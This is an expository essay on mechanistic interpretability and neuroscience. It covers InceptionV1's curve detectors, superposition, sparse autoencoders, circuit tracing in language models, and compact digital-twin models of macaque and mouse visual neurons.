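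Crook and Kästner are right that a model can be informative even if it is hard to understand. But their reply depends on somebody analyzing the model, and until then the scientist has only its predictions. Chirimuuta's two cases show a trend in the models people have built, but they do not show that accuracy requires complexity. A compact model that kept a large network's accuracy would show that the trade-off does not hold for the neurons it described, and researchers have begun to look for such models of the visual cortex.

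### Four answers to one question

Some of this disagreement comes from people asking for different kinds of explanation. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021), sets out several that philosophers have described. Applied to InceptionV1's ability to recognise a dog's head whichever way it faces, they would lead to answers like these:

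| Kind of explanation | What it describes | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive | The parts and how they interact | Two pathways, one for each direction, inhibit each other and feed a single unit |
| Etiological | The causes that led to the result | Training on dogs facing both ways strengthened the connections that improved the network's guesses |
| Functional | Simpler abilities that add up to the whole, whatever carries them out | Detect heads facing left, detect heads facing right, and accept either |
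| Minimal model | What very different systems with the same behavior have in common | The few properties that any system needs to treat an object and its mirror image alike |

Thompson counts the first two as causal explanations. On her reading, Lillicrap and Kording offer etiological explanations, while most neuroscientists who ask for a mechanism want a constitutive one. Both can be worth having, but even a complete explanation of one kind doesn't provide the other. A full history of how training produced the dog-head circuit, for example, wouldn't describe the circuit. Lillicrap and Kording's advice therefore mostly replaces the original question instead of answering it.

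When researchers report that a model "explains" half the variance in a brain area, they are measuring only how well the model predicts activity there, which is none of the four.

Thompson also objects to making human comprehension the standard. An explanation sent by aliens could be true even if nobody on Earth could follow it. What scientists find intelligible also changes as they develop new tools and concepts, so a network that baffles everyone today may make sense later. She treats explanations as the goal and intelligibility as a constraint on the search for them. But Olah hopes that people will learn new methods from networks, which requires explanations they can follow.

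### Trying neuroscience's tools on networks

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes a research programme based on these doubts. Neuroscientists check individual findings by repeating experiments, but they rarely check whether a method of analysis leads to true explanations. Feeling that one understands is a poor guide to whether an explanation is true, and Lindsay quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding".

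She applies a tool to a trained network, uses the result to form a hypothesis about how the network works, and then runs the experiment that would best test it, which is often impossible in an animal. If the prediction fails, the tool has produced a plausible but false story. The researcher has perfect data, so nobody can blame the failure on an unrecorded brain region or a change in mood, as they could with an animal.

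Lindsay prefers networks to a microprocessor because they are more like brains, with weighted inputs and parallel processing, and have had some success at predicting neural activity. She also considers it an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works. Researchers who know the answer may steer the analysis towards it, and a tool that uncovers a mechanism nobody had imagined has passed a harder test. The disadvantage is that a follow-up experiment can confirm a prediction without showing that the explanation is complete, whereas Jonas and Kording could compare their results with the chip's full design.

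Researchers had already run several tests of this kind, asking whether units with sharp preferences matter most to a network's performance, as physiologists have long tended to assume about neurons. Lindsay reports that selectivity mattered far less than the neuroscience literature suggests, and that strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance. This is compatible with Bau and colleagues' results on ski-resort units, which stood out because removing them hurt performance, regardless of how sharp their preferences were.

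Representational similarity analysis also did badly. A 2019 study of recurrent networks found that the distances the method relies on depend partly on features unrelated to what a network does. Analysing certain features of how the networks' activity changed over time gave more consistent results.

Experiments with other aims have since tested some of the same tools. The pixels that Bowers and colleagues planted produced misleading scores for both representational similarity and neural predictivity. Neural predictivity scores were also misleading in the research on language models and the auditory cortex, until researchers disrupted the information about word length. Interventions can also fail in real networks, but this one corrected a mistake that the score alone couldn't reveal.

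Researchers have applied the tools to networks much more often than they have tested them there. The Transmitter's *Trading places* lists tuning curves, similarity analysis, nonlinear dynamics and ablation among the methods neuroscientists have brought to networks, and adds that machine learning researchers often reinvent similar ones. Passing Lindsay's test wouldn't guarantee that a tool works on a brain, where recordings are noisy and cover only some of the cells. But if a tool misleads researchers about a network they can record completely, more brain data won't be enough to fix the tool.

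## Can a network's mechanism be read from its weights and rebuilt?

The best evidence that complete access to a network can lead to an explanation comes from ten units in module 3b of InceptionV1. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each prefers curves at a different angle. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe these curve detectors as a borderline case between edge detectors, which researchers broadly agreed that networks contain, and detectors for ears, cars or faces, which many doubted. Curves are also easy to draw, and the units are close enough to the pixels to trace every connection back to the image.

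### Testing the curve detectors

When Olah's group optimized an image to activate one of these units, they always got a curve, even after adding a term that rewarded variety. This is good evidence that curves themselves cause the response. The images also contained short lines sticking out from the curve like the teeth of a comb. The group had several explanations for these lines but did not clearly favour any of them.

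They then checked ordinary photographs, focusing on unit 379. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the unit had responded to each. The strongest responses came from curves at the expected angle, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Many of the strongest images showed clocks, so the unit might have been a clock detector. To test this, the group multiplied each earlier unit's activity by its weight to get its contribution to unit 379's total. The contributions followed the curves in the pictures.

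Weak responses are harder to interpret. Unit 379 responds in about 11 per cent of cases, usually faintly, and only a small minority of those cases involve clear curves. When the group weighted each response by its strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the total. They attributed part of the rest to labelling errors, because some supposedly unrelated images turned out on closer inspection to contain faint curves that Cammarata had missed. This is plausible, but Olah and colleagues concede that the units might have a rare second function.

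Photographs don't come with a record of each curve's angle, so the group also drew their own curves, much as physiologists draw bars. Some simple drawings raised a unit's response to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference. A sharp corner produced some response when one of its lines ran along the preferred curve, and the response grew as the group rounded the corner off. The drawings also exposed a weakness, in that a barely visible change in angle or curvature could shift the response by several standard deviations.

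Finally, the group plotted tuning curves for all ten units. As they rotated a photograph of a curve, one unit's response faded and its neighbour's grew. The ten units covered most of the circle, and other units that respond to two curves at once helped fill the gaps at a few angles.

### From lines to curves

The weights show how the units produce the responses seen in these tests. Gabor filters feed crude line detectors, which feed better line detectors and small early curve detectors. Both of these feed the curve detectors in 3b.

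A simplified version has three positions in a row and a unit that should respond to a curve shaped like a hill:

| Position | Line that adds 1 | Line that subtracts 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Rising | Falling |
| Middle | Level | Upright |
| Right | Falling | Rising |

A hill has a rising line, a level line and a falling line in the right places, so its total is 3. A straight level line matches only in the middle, so its total is 1. A valley also matches in the middle, but its sides are reversed, so its total is 1 − 2 = −1. After adding an offset of −1 and setting negative results to zero, the unit outputs 2 for the hill and 0 for the other two.

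The real weights follow the same plan with more positions. Olah and colleagues show the 5 by 5 grid of weights that connects an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation. The strong positive weights in the grid form a curve. Early detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit the later detector at every point along that curve.

To get a detector for a curve that bulges to the right, one rotates the hill's wiring by 90 degrees clockwise. The three positions now run from top to bottom, and the lines that excite the unit are falling, upright and rising. If $W_{a\to b}(p)$ is the weight at position $p$ from an early detector that prefers angle $a$ to a later one that prefers angle $b$, then for any rotation $\alpha$ that takes one detector to another,

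$$W_{a+\alpha\to b+\alpha}(R_\alpha p)\approx W_{a\to b}(p)$$

where $R_\alpha$ rotates the position by the same amount. This is called equivariance. Nobody built it into InceptionV1, whose architecture repeats filters across positions but not across angles. This symmetry is what let Olah treat rotated copies as a single unit.

### Writing the weights by hand

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested this account by setting the weights of a blank network themselves to build curve detectors without training. A small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, according to Olah (2020) in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. The artificial units responded to drawn curves approximately as the trained ones did across a range of angles and radii, but were less robust to changes in colour and texture.

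Rebuilding is a stricter test than describing because a description can leave things out without anyone noticing. The description "lines combine into curves" doesn't specify how strongly a line at the wrong angle should inhibit the unit, but someone writing the weights has to choose a number. If the idea behind that number is wrong, the unit will probably respond to the wrong things. The curve circuit comes close to passing Lillicrap and Kording's test of a good description, at least for a small part of a network.

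*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) concludes from the resemblance that the researchers correctly identified how this part of InceptionV1 is organized. The resemblance alone doesn't establish that, because two different circuits can give the same answers. Suppose a unit should respond when exactly one of two features is present, with strengths $a$ and $b$. Either of these circuits would do:

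$$y_1=a+b-2\max(0,\,a+b-1)\qquad y_2=\max(0,\,a-b)+\max(0,\,b-a)$$

If each feature is either absent (0) or fully present (1), both circuits give 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise. But if both features are present at half strength, the first circuit gives 1 and the second gives 0. The circuits also respond differently to ablation. Silencing $\max(0,a-b)$ in the second circuit removes its response to $a$ alone. Silencing the only $\max$ term in the first circuit leaves that response intact, but the circuit then gives 2 when both features are fully present.

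This doubt applies less to the curve circuit than to most circuits, because the group read its wiring pattern from the trained weights before writing their own weights. But Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. Some of these may provide the tolerance for colour and texture that the replacement lacked.

Another test is to put a replacement into the network and see whether the later layers can still use it. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* applies this test to AlexNet. For each of the 1,000 categories, an algorithm scores the connections by how much they contribute to that category's output unit, then removes the lowest-scoring ones. The median circuit needed only 5 per cent of the connections to keep 85 per cent of the original substitution score. The remaining connections are still trained weights,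 which someone would have to explain.

Researchers can also test an explanation of how a network works by predicting the effect of editing the network. When Olah's group removed the unit that detects right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals facing right.

The group expected to spend a week on the ten curve detectors but spent months. In 2020, Olah estimated that they understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80 per cent of those in the early layers. He added that nobody fully understood any non-trivial network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) still finds that most research in the field addresses only fragments of the goal.

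Some of the method has carried over to vision transformers, a newer design that processes images without InceptionV1's convolutional layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces how one of these networks detects the upper half of a curve. Line detectors combine into a simple curve detector, which combines with more line detectors to make a more complex one.

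### Three features in two units

The method works best when each unit has one meaning, but many units have several. Unit 55 in module 4e of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization shows whiskers, furry legs and shiny metal, so the unit isn't detecting a subtle property shared by cats and cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them connects 25 pairs of meanings, so nobody can interpret that weight by itself.

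Olah and colleagues found a case where the network seemed to create this problem for no obvious reason. A unit in layer 4c detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no dedicated car unit, and the information about cars is spread over several units that mainly detect other things, especially dogs.

They call this superposition and think that it saves units. Take two units, whose outputs can be negative, and three features. Each feature adds a fixed pair of numbers to the units' outputs:

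$$A=(1,\,0)\qquad B=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)\qquad C=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

On a graph, the three features' pairs of numbers are arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. To check for a feature, a later unit multiplies each of the two outputs by the matching number in that feature's pair, adds the products and sets a negative total to zero.

| Features present | Outputs of the two units | Later reading for A, B, C |
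|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5, 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5, −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Two units can therefore represent three features perfectly if only one is present at a time. When two are present, each appears at half strength, and when all three are present they cancel out. The arrangement suits features that rarely occur together, such as cars and dogs. It also makes individual units hard to interpret, since the first unit's output changes with all three features.

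A layer of $n$ units can have at most $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A large layer can therefore hold many more features than it has units, with only slight interference between any two of them.

A polysemantic unit can have separate circuits for the different features it responds to. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) describes a unit that responds to both terriers and metal cylinders. The researchers looked for the connections needed to preserve each response and found two distinct circuits. When they divided the same images at random, the two circuits overlapped, so the separation wasn't just a result of splitting the images.

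### Pictures and lesions that mislead

Feature visualization was the first test of the curve detectors, but it is less reliable than it looks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, by Zhimin Hu and colleagues, cites Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2024) as part of the evidence that the method can produce convincing pictures that are only weakly connected to the computation they are supposed to explain.

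It is easy to see how this could happen. Suppose a unit's response is

$$r=c+10\max(0,\,n-3)$$

where $c$ is the strength of a curve, at most 5, and $n$ is the strength of some fine pattern that never exceeds 2 in photographs. For every photograph, the second term is zero and the unit is a perfect curve detector. An optimizer isn't limited to photographs. If it can raise $n$ to 5, the pattern contributes 20 to the response and the curve at most 5, so the pattern may dominate the picture. The picture does show something that activates the unit, but not what the unit does in ordinary use. The tests with photographs and drawn curves guard against this mistake, which is why the case for curve detectors doesn't depend on visualization alone.

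Selectivity can also be a poor guide to a unit's importance, as Lindsay noted and Ari Morcos and colleagues (2018) found. Removing a selective unit may have little effect if several others carry the same information, and a unit with no clear preference may contribute a little to many categories. Similarly, Hu and colleagues describe a study of the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in planning, in which researchers excluded the individually selective neurons and could still read task information from the remaining neurons.

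Ablation, or removing a component, tests its importance directly, but the rest of the network can compensate. When Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda (2024) removed attention heads from language models, later components partly made up for the loss, by an amount that varied with the input. Suppose a head adds 5 points to the score for the right answer, and when it is removed, a later head's contribution rises from 1 point to 4. The score falls by only 2 points, which understates the first head's contribution by more than half.

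Interventions can also make a part seem more necessary than it is. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing a region involved in song disrupts singing at once. But if researchers destroy the region permanently, the birds sing badly for a while and then recover. Hu and colleagues attribute the sudden effect to disturbance of the circuits that the region feeds, so the disruption doesn't show that the region itself performs the lost function.

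An ablation is a much better test if the researcher first predicts which later units will change, in which direction and for which images, because compensation or a general disturbance is unlikely to produce that exact pattern.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are the main answer to superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. If $x$ is the layer's activity, then

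$$f=\max(0,\,W_e x+b_e)\qquad \hat x=W_d f+b_d$$

and training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The list $f$ is usually much longer than $x$. The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activity. The second penalises feature activity, so most entries in $f$ end up at zero for any given input. Some versions instead keep only the largest few entries. Each column of $W_d$ gives one feature's direction in the layer. In the example with two units, an autoencoder with three features should ideally find the three arrows, since each input with one feature present would then need only one nonzero entry in $f$.

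*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* describes an influential result by Trenton Bricken and colleagues (2023), who broke down a layer of 512 units in a language model into more than 4,000 features. A person who didn't know whether each example came from a feature or a unit rated the features much more interpretable than the units.

Gorton applied the technique to InceptionV1 in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024). Some of the features matched the known curve units, and others filled most of the gaps between those units' preferred angles. Gorton first had to fix a widely available copy of the network, because converting it for different software had slightly changed one normalization step and significantly altered the network's behavior. Researchers who think they are studying the same network therefore need to check that their software performs the same calculations,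 as well as that the weights match.

Sparse autoencoders don't give a unique list of features. Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) argue that the features these autoencoders find aren't a standard set of basic parts. Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that retraining the same autoencoder from a different random start can change individual features, although the larger subspaces they occupy are reproducible. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the known failings, along with duplicated features and features that split into several.

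Curves show how splitting can happen. Suppose a layer represents the angle $\theta$ of a curve as the point $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$ on a circle, and an autoencoder must describe each point with one active feature. Features are fixed directions, so a curve that falls between two of them is described imperfectly. If the features are evenly spaced, the worst error depends on how many there are:

| Features around the circle | Greatest distance from a feature | Greatest share of squared activity missed |
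|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22.5° | 14.6% |
| 16 | 11.25° | 3.8% |
| 36 | 5° | 0.8% |

A longer list of features always reduces the error, and each curve still activates only one feature, so the penalty on activity does little to discourage adding more. No property of the circle makes 8, 16 or 36 the right number of features.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that the many separate curve features found in InceptionV1 are a product of the autoencoder rather than of the network. It instead groups several directions into a block that is active or inactive as a whole, and the position inside the block can vary continuously. One block covered curves at every angle. Inside it, the researchers also found components that stay the same when the curve turns by 180 or 120 degrees, which a list of separate curve detectors wouldn't have revealed.

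This new description is compatible with the hand-written circuit, whose units respond much like the trained ones whether people count them as ten features or as samples from one continuous code. But it weakens the idea that features are the network's natural parts, because several different lists of features may be equally accurate. If so, an explanation that depends on one particular list is less secure than one that makes the same predictions with any of them.

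### Tracing circuits in language models

In language models, researchers have tried to automate much of what Olah's group did by hand. An early success was finding a circuit of attention heads that identifies the indirect object of a clause. For example, the model should complete "Anna and Tom had an apple, and Tom gave it to" with "Anna". Finding such circuits one at a time is slow, and the units involved are often polysemantic.

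Circuit tracing, which Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues described in 2025, is a more general method. It works roughly as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Instead of reconstructing a layer's activity, it uses sparse features to imitate the computations in the model's layers, and a feature in one layer can contribute directly to later ones.
2. Use it to replace those parts of the original model, and run a prompt through the result.
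3. Hold the attention patterns fixed and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word. As with the clock pictures, a contribution is an activity multiplied by a weight.
4. Keep the largest contributions and draw them as a graph from the prompt to the answer.
5. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

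Such a graph explains one answer to one prompt, and it can reveal intermediate steps that the model never writes down. For instance, a model asked for the main language of the country whose capital is Lima might first activate a feature for Peru. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports evidence for circuits that support such multi-step reasoning.

The replacement is only approximate, however. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, largely follows Ameisen's procedure. The best replacement in that paper had about 79 features active at a time and chose the correct next token (a word or part of a word) 59 per cent of the time, which Goodfire considers consistent with the original results.

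The 59 per cent measures how well the replacement imitates the model, not the share of the model's behavior that researchers can explain. That share could be lower, because a replacement can reach the same token as the model by a different route, as the two small circuits with identical answers did. It could be higher for particular prompts if researchers track the replacement's errors and find they don't matter there. To measure the share that circuit tracing explains, researchers would need a fair sample of prompts, rather than a collection of good examples, and a rule, set in advance, for what counts as explaining the model's behavior on a prompt.

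### Five principles for inferring a mechanism

Hu and colleagues propose five principles to prevent researchers from claiming more than their evidence supports. They also warn that every result depends partly on how it was measured. Their principles apply to any network, but the curve detectors make them easier to follow:

| Principle | A question about the curve detectors |
|---|---|
| Treat the choice of parts as a hypothesis | Are the ten units the right parts, or is there one continuous code for angle? |
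| Separate information that is present from information that is used | Do detectors for circles and spirals depend on the curve detectors? |
| Separate the fact that a part matters from what it does | Does silencing one curve detector affect circles only at the angles it should detect? |
| Find out how the parts depend on one another | Do early curve detectors supply the later ones, or can lines do the job alone? |
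| Look for what stays the same, then reconsider the choice of parts | Does the same account hold when individual units change? |

The second principle addresses the common mistake of assuming that a network uses every property a linear probe can detect in it. Language models, for example, encode some facts about grammar that they don't need for the task they were trained on. In people, researchers can detect an object's category in many visual areas, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise the object.

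Hu and colleagues illustrate the fourth principle with an experiment on mice. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons in a region on each side of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern, but when they silenced both, the pattern didn't recover before the movement was due. Together, the results suggest that either side can hold the plan and that an intact side can restore the other. If the researchers had silenced only one side, they might have concluded that it didn't matter.

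The fifth principle allows for explanations that still hold when the parts change. Some circuits in language models carry out much the same algorithm at different stages of training and in models of different sizes, but with different components. In such cases, it is better to explain the algorithm than the role of any one component.

The work on the curve circuit does well on the middle three principles. The group traced where the curve detectors get their input, checked that detectors for circles and spirals use them as expected, and rebuilt the units from their account of the wiring. The work is weakest on the first principle because of the block analysis. The principles help identify the next experiment to run, but they are less helpful for judging how much evidence is enough. A researcher could follow all five and still have explained only a tiny part of a network.

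### A test both sides could accept

In 2020, Olah challenged researchers to understand one network completely and suggested InceptionV1, but he also asked how anyone would define success. Lillicrap and Kording's requirement of a short description that works offers one possible definition. Researchers could replace the trained layers with hand-written ones, starting from the pixels. As they went, they could measure the length of the description, the network's accuracy on new photographs, and how often they correctly predicted the effects of edits.

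The curve circuit is only a start on this task, since its weights, about 50,000 of them, are by a rough count less than 1 per cent of the network. Olah's optimism would be justified for at least one network if researchers could replace the rest with a description that people can read, without losing much accuracy. But if each improvement in accuracy required thousands more special cases, Lillicrap and Kording would be right that most of what the network has learned can't be summarised.

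The answer might differ from layer to layer. Edges and curves look much the same at every angle, so a short description can cover them. Later layers respond to objects such as terriers and fire engines, which are not rotated versions of each other and need separate descriptions. The two sides' predictions therefore differ most for the later layers. Having two teams describe the same layers independently would also help. They might divide the network into different features, but if both understood it, they should predict the same results when someone changes a weight.

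## Can brains be given the access that networks allow?

Neuroscientists can't edit a chosen connection in a monkey's brain, but they can experiment on a digital twin, a network trained to respond as particular neurons do. If twins are faithful enough, researchers could have many of Olah's six advantages when studying brains too, which would weaken the argument for studying artificial networks first.

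Unlike most of the networks on Brain-Score, a digital twin learns, at least in part, from the neurons' own responses.

### The inception loop

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, introduced the standard way of building a twin and checking it against the animal. They worked with five mice, in four steps:

1. On the first day, an awake mouse sees 5,100 photographs, each for half a second, while a microscope films the calcium signals of more than 2,000 neurons in the upper part of V1. A hundred of the photographs appear ten times, which shows how reliably each neuron responds.
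2. A convolutional network learns to predict the recorded responses. All the neurons share its three convolutional layers, and each neuron has its own readout from them. The network also takes account of where the mouse was looking, how wide its pupils were and whether it was running.
3. For each chosen neuron $i$, the researchers use feature visualization on the network to find the image $x^*=\arg\max_x \hat r_i(x)$, where $\hat r_i(x)$ is the predicted response to image $x$.
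4. From the next day, the mouse sees these images among others. A three-dimensional scan of the tissue lets the researchers find the same neurons again.

The network achieved 77.8 per cent of the accuracy that the noise in the recordings allowed. Many of the optimized images contained sharp corners, checkerboards or curved strokes, and did not look like Gabor filters. Walker and colleagues matched the images for contrast and compared each neuron's response to its optimized image with its response to several rivals:

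| Rival image | Neurons tested | Stronger response to the optimized image | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best image according to a linear model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor filter | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best of 5,000 photographs, cropped to the same area | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The network had therefore learned something about these neurons that the textbook description leaves out. But Walker and colleagues picked 150 neurons per mouse that responded reliably and that both the network and the linear model predicted reasonably well, so the results are weaker evidence about the noisier majority.

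In the same year, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, used a similar method in area V4 of macaques. They fitted a model of each recording site to the internal activity of AlexNet, according to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, which reuses their data from three monkeys. They designed some synthetic images to make one site as active as possible, and others to produce a chosen pattern of activity across a group of sites. The neurons' responses came close enough to these targets for Bashivan and colleagues to call this control. However, they controlled the neurons only through what the monkeys saw, which changed the neurons' activity for a fraction of a second and did not change their connections.

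### From 60 million parameters to about 12,000

A twin with millions of weights gives neuroscientists a second system to explain. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) asked how small a twin can be before its predictions get worse. They began with a network of 60 million parameters that predicted responses in macaque V4, then compressed it into models with comparable accuracy and 5,000 times fewer parameters, or about 12,000 each. (The 5,000 figure is from the paper's abstract; a Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory news release, *AI, monkey brains, and the virtue of small thinking*, gives the compressed size as about a thousandth of the original.)

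Their 2023 preprint, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, describes how they did it. Three monkeys each had a grid of 96 electrodes implanted in V4. In a typical session, they kept their eyes on a dot while about 2,000 different images flashed up for a tenth of a second each. The training data came from 44 sessions with about 50 neurons in each. The electrodes shift slightly over time, so Cowley and colleagues treated every session's neurons as new.

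They alternated between recording and training, and used the current network to choose some of the next images. The network was an ensemble, a set of small networks whose predictions they averaged. From 500,000 candidate photographs, they picked those for which the small networks' predictions differed most, because the monkey's response would show which predictions were more accurate. They also made "gaudy" images by setting each pixel's red, green and blue values to either zero or the maximum. Training on both kinds of image gave better predictions than training on random photographs.

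The ensemble took its input from a middle layer of ResNet50, a network already trained to recognise objects. On sessions held back from training, the ensemble explained about 60 per cent of the explainable variance. ResNet50 with the usual weighted sum explained 45 per cent, the best result of any network trained only on recognition.

Cowley and colleagues then compressed the ensemble in two stages. In the first, called distillation, they ran 12 million photographs through the ensemble and trained a much smaller network of five layers to reproduce its predictions for one neuron. Those predictions contain no noise, and they cover far more photographs than a monkey could be shown. When they trained the small network directly on the recordings instead, it overfitted and explained only 11 per cent of the variance. In the second stage, called pruning, they removed the filters that contributed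 least, retrained what was left and stopped once accuracy had fallen by 5 per cent relative to the ensemble.

They repeated this for each neuron. The typical compact model had 164 filters, compared with about 150,000 in the ensemble, and explained 55 per cent of the variance. A person can look at all of its filters in one diagram.

Chirimuuta's trade-off between prediction and understanding seemed to rule out this kind of result. The compact models are far simpler than ResNet50 and predict V4 better. However, finding them still required building the large model first, and 12,000 numbers are far more than the few needed for a formula like the Gabor filter. The models also do not refute Lillicrap and Kording, who doubted that anyone could summarise everything a network has learned about objects, because one V4 neuron does a much smaller job. The models leave almost half of the explainable variance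 unexplained, and they predict only a neuron's average response to a briefly flashed image. They do not cover attention, adaptation or the variation from one trial to the next.

Each neuron's compact model has twelve thousand numbers, but neurons don't need completely separate sets, because the models have similar filters in their first three layers. The models differ mainly in the later layers, which have far fewer filters and combine the shared ones in ways specific to each neuron. Cowley and colleagues call this step consolidation.

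To find out how much models of different neurons could share, the researchers built a single model in which all the held-out neurons used the same first three layers. With only ten filters in each of those layers, it predicted V4 responses better than ResNet50 did, and accuracy levelled off at about 50 filters per layer. Filters with fixed random weights did worse, so the content of the shared filters matters. According to the 2026 paper, models of neurons in V1 and IT can also be heavily compressed.

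### How a compact model detects a dot

One compact model responded most to pictures with three or four small dots. Cowley and colleagues showed it dots of different sizes and silenced its filters to find out where the preference for small dots came from. Silencing a single filter in the fourth layer removed this preference. No single filter in the third layer had that effect, so they silenced third-layer filters one after another, always choosing the one that affected the preference least. They could silence 40 of the 54 before the preference changed much.

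Six of the filters that mattered most were examined. Four respond to the curved corners of a dot, one corner each, and excite the next stage. The other two respond to long edges and inhibit that stage. The size preference depends on where the four excitatory signals land.

A simplified version has one dimension and two filters. One filter responds to the dot's left edge, but its response is placed two steps to the right of the edge. The other responds to the right edge, and its response is placed two steps to the left. The next unit adds the two responses at each position, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero.

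| Dot centred at 0 | Left edge reported at | Right edge reported at | Highest total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Radius 5 | −3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The filter responses to the small dot coincide, so their total exceeds the threshold, while the responses to the large dot do not coincide. In the real model, the long edges of a large dot also activate the two inhibitory filters, which lower the total further. A very tiny dot also falls short of the threshold, because it hardly activates the corner filters.

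None of the filters in this model detects dots. Cowley and colleagues looked for round filters, like the receptive fields in the retina, and found none, though a physiologist guessing at the mechanism might well have started with them.

The model leads to two predictions about the monkey. A dot-selective neuron in V4 should receive excitation from cells that respond to small curved corners and inhibition from cells that respond to long edges. A given cell in V1 or V2 should feed many V4 neurons with quite different preferences, directly or through other cells, instead of belonging to a circuit for dots or a circuit for curves. Cowley and colleagues suggest testing these predictions by tracing the anatomy and disturbing the circuit.

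### Content that drives only the stand-in

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah raises a doubt about optimizing images through a model of a neuron, and it applies to all of these experiments. Everything in the image is there because it raised the model's output, but some of it may not affect the neuron itself.

Showing the picture to the animal does not fully answer him. Suppose a neuron's response is $r=c$, where $c$ is the strength of a curve, and its twin has learned $\hat r=c+n$, where $n$ is the strength of a fine pattern that is almost absent from photographs. For a photograph with $c=2$ and $n=0$, both give 2, so the difference goes unnoticed. The optimizer then raises $c$ and $n$ to 5 each. The twin predicts 10 and the neuron gives 5, which is two and a half times its response to the photograph. The experiment looks like a success, although half of the twin's predicted response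 came from a pattern the neuron ignores.

In this example, the neuron responds only half as strongly as the twin predicted, which is one sign of trouble. A similar shortfall occurred in V4 when Cowley and colleagues showed monkeys images synthesized from the compact models. The neurons responded about 2.5 times as strongly to these images as to random photographs, and about 2.4 times as strongly to the best real photographs, which the same models had picked from 500,000. The models had predicted clearly stronger responses to the synthetic images than to the best photographs. Cowley and colleagues conclude that the models were overconfident about images unlike photographs.

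A more recent inception loop in mice had a smaller shortfall. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) made 20 images for each neuron that differed from one another as much as possible while still driving the twin to at least 85 per cent of its response to the best image. In the animals, the neurons' responses to these images averaged 75 per cent of their response to the best image.

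Other controls deal with other ways of being misled:

- **A picture that excites everything.** If an image were simply rich in contrast, many neurons would respond to it. Both Walker's and Ding's groups showed each neuron the images made for other neurons, and it responded most to its own.
- **A picture that is merely close to the right one.** Ding and colleagues took the best image for each neuron and changed it in random directions, by as much as their 20 images differed from it. They also found natural images at the same distance. Both sets drove the neurons much less.
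- **A twin that has learned the wrong features.** Cowley and colleagues altered photographs by an average of only 4 per cent of the full range of pixel brightness, in whichever direction the compact model predicted would change the response most. The altered photographs looked much the same as the originals. One kind raised the neurons' responses by 84 per cent on average, and the other lowered them by 33 per cent.

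The last result is the most persuasive. There are countless ways to change a photograph slightly, and most should have little effect on a neuron. If the model had relied largely on features that the neuron doesn't respond to, changes tailored to the model would mostly have failed to alter the neuron's response.

The direct way to test for the pattern $n$ is to delete it from the picture and see whether the neuron's response falls. Ding's 20 images provide an indirect test. If the neuron still fires strongly when part of the image differs, the exact content of that part can't be essential. The group used this reasoning to find the two-part receptive fields named in their paper's title.

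Researchers can also test images directly on the neuron, without a twin. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy* (2026) scored each image by a macaque neuron's firing rate. A program generated a batch of images, the monkey looked at them, and the program used the firing rates to propose the next batch. This avoids selecting image features that excite only the twin. But the search is slow because the monkey has to see every image, and it can find only images that the generator is able to draw. The generator may also add something irrelevant, such as a background that usually goes with an object. The researchers ran two different generators side by side for each neuron, so they could at least compare the results.

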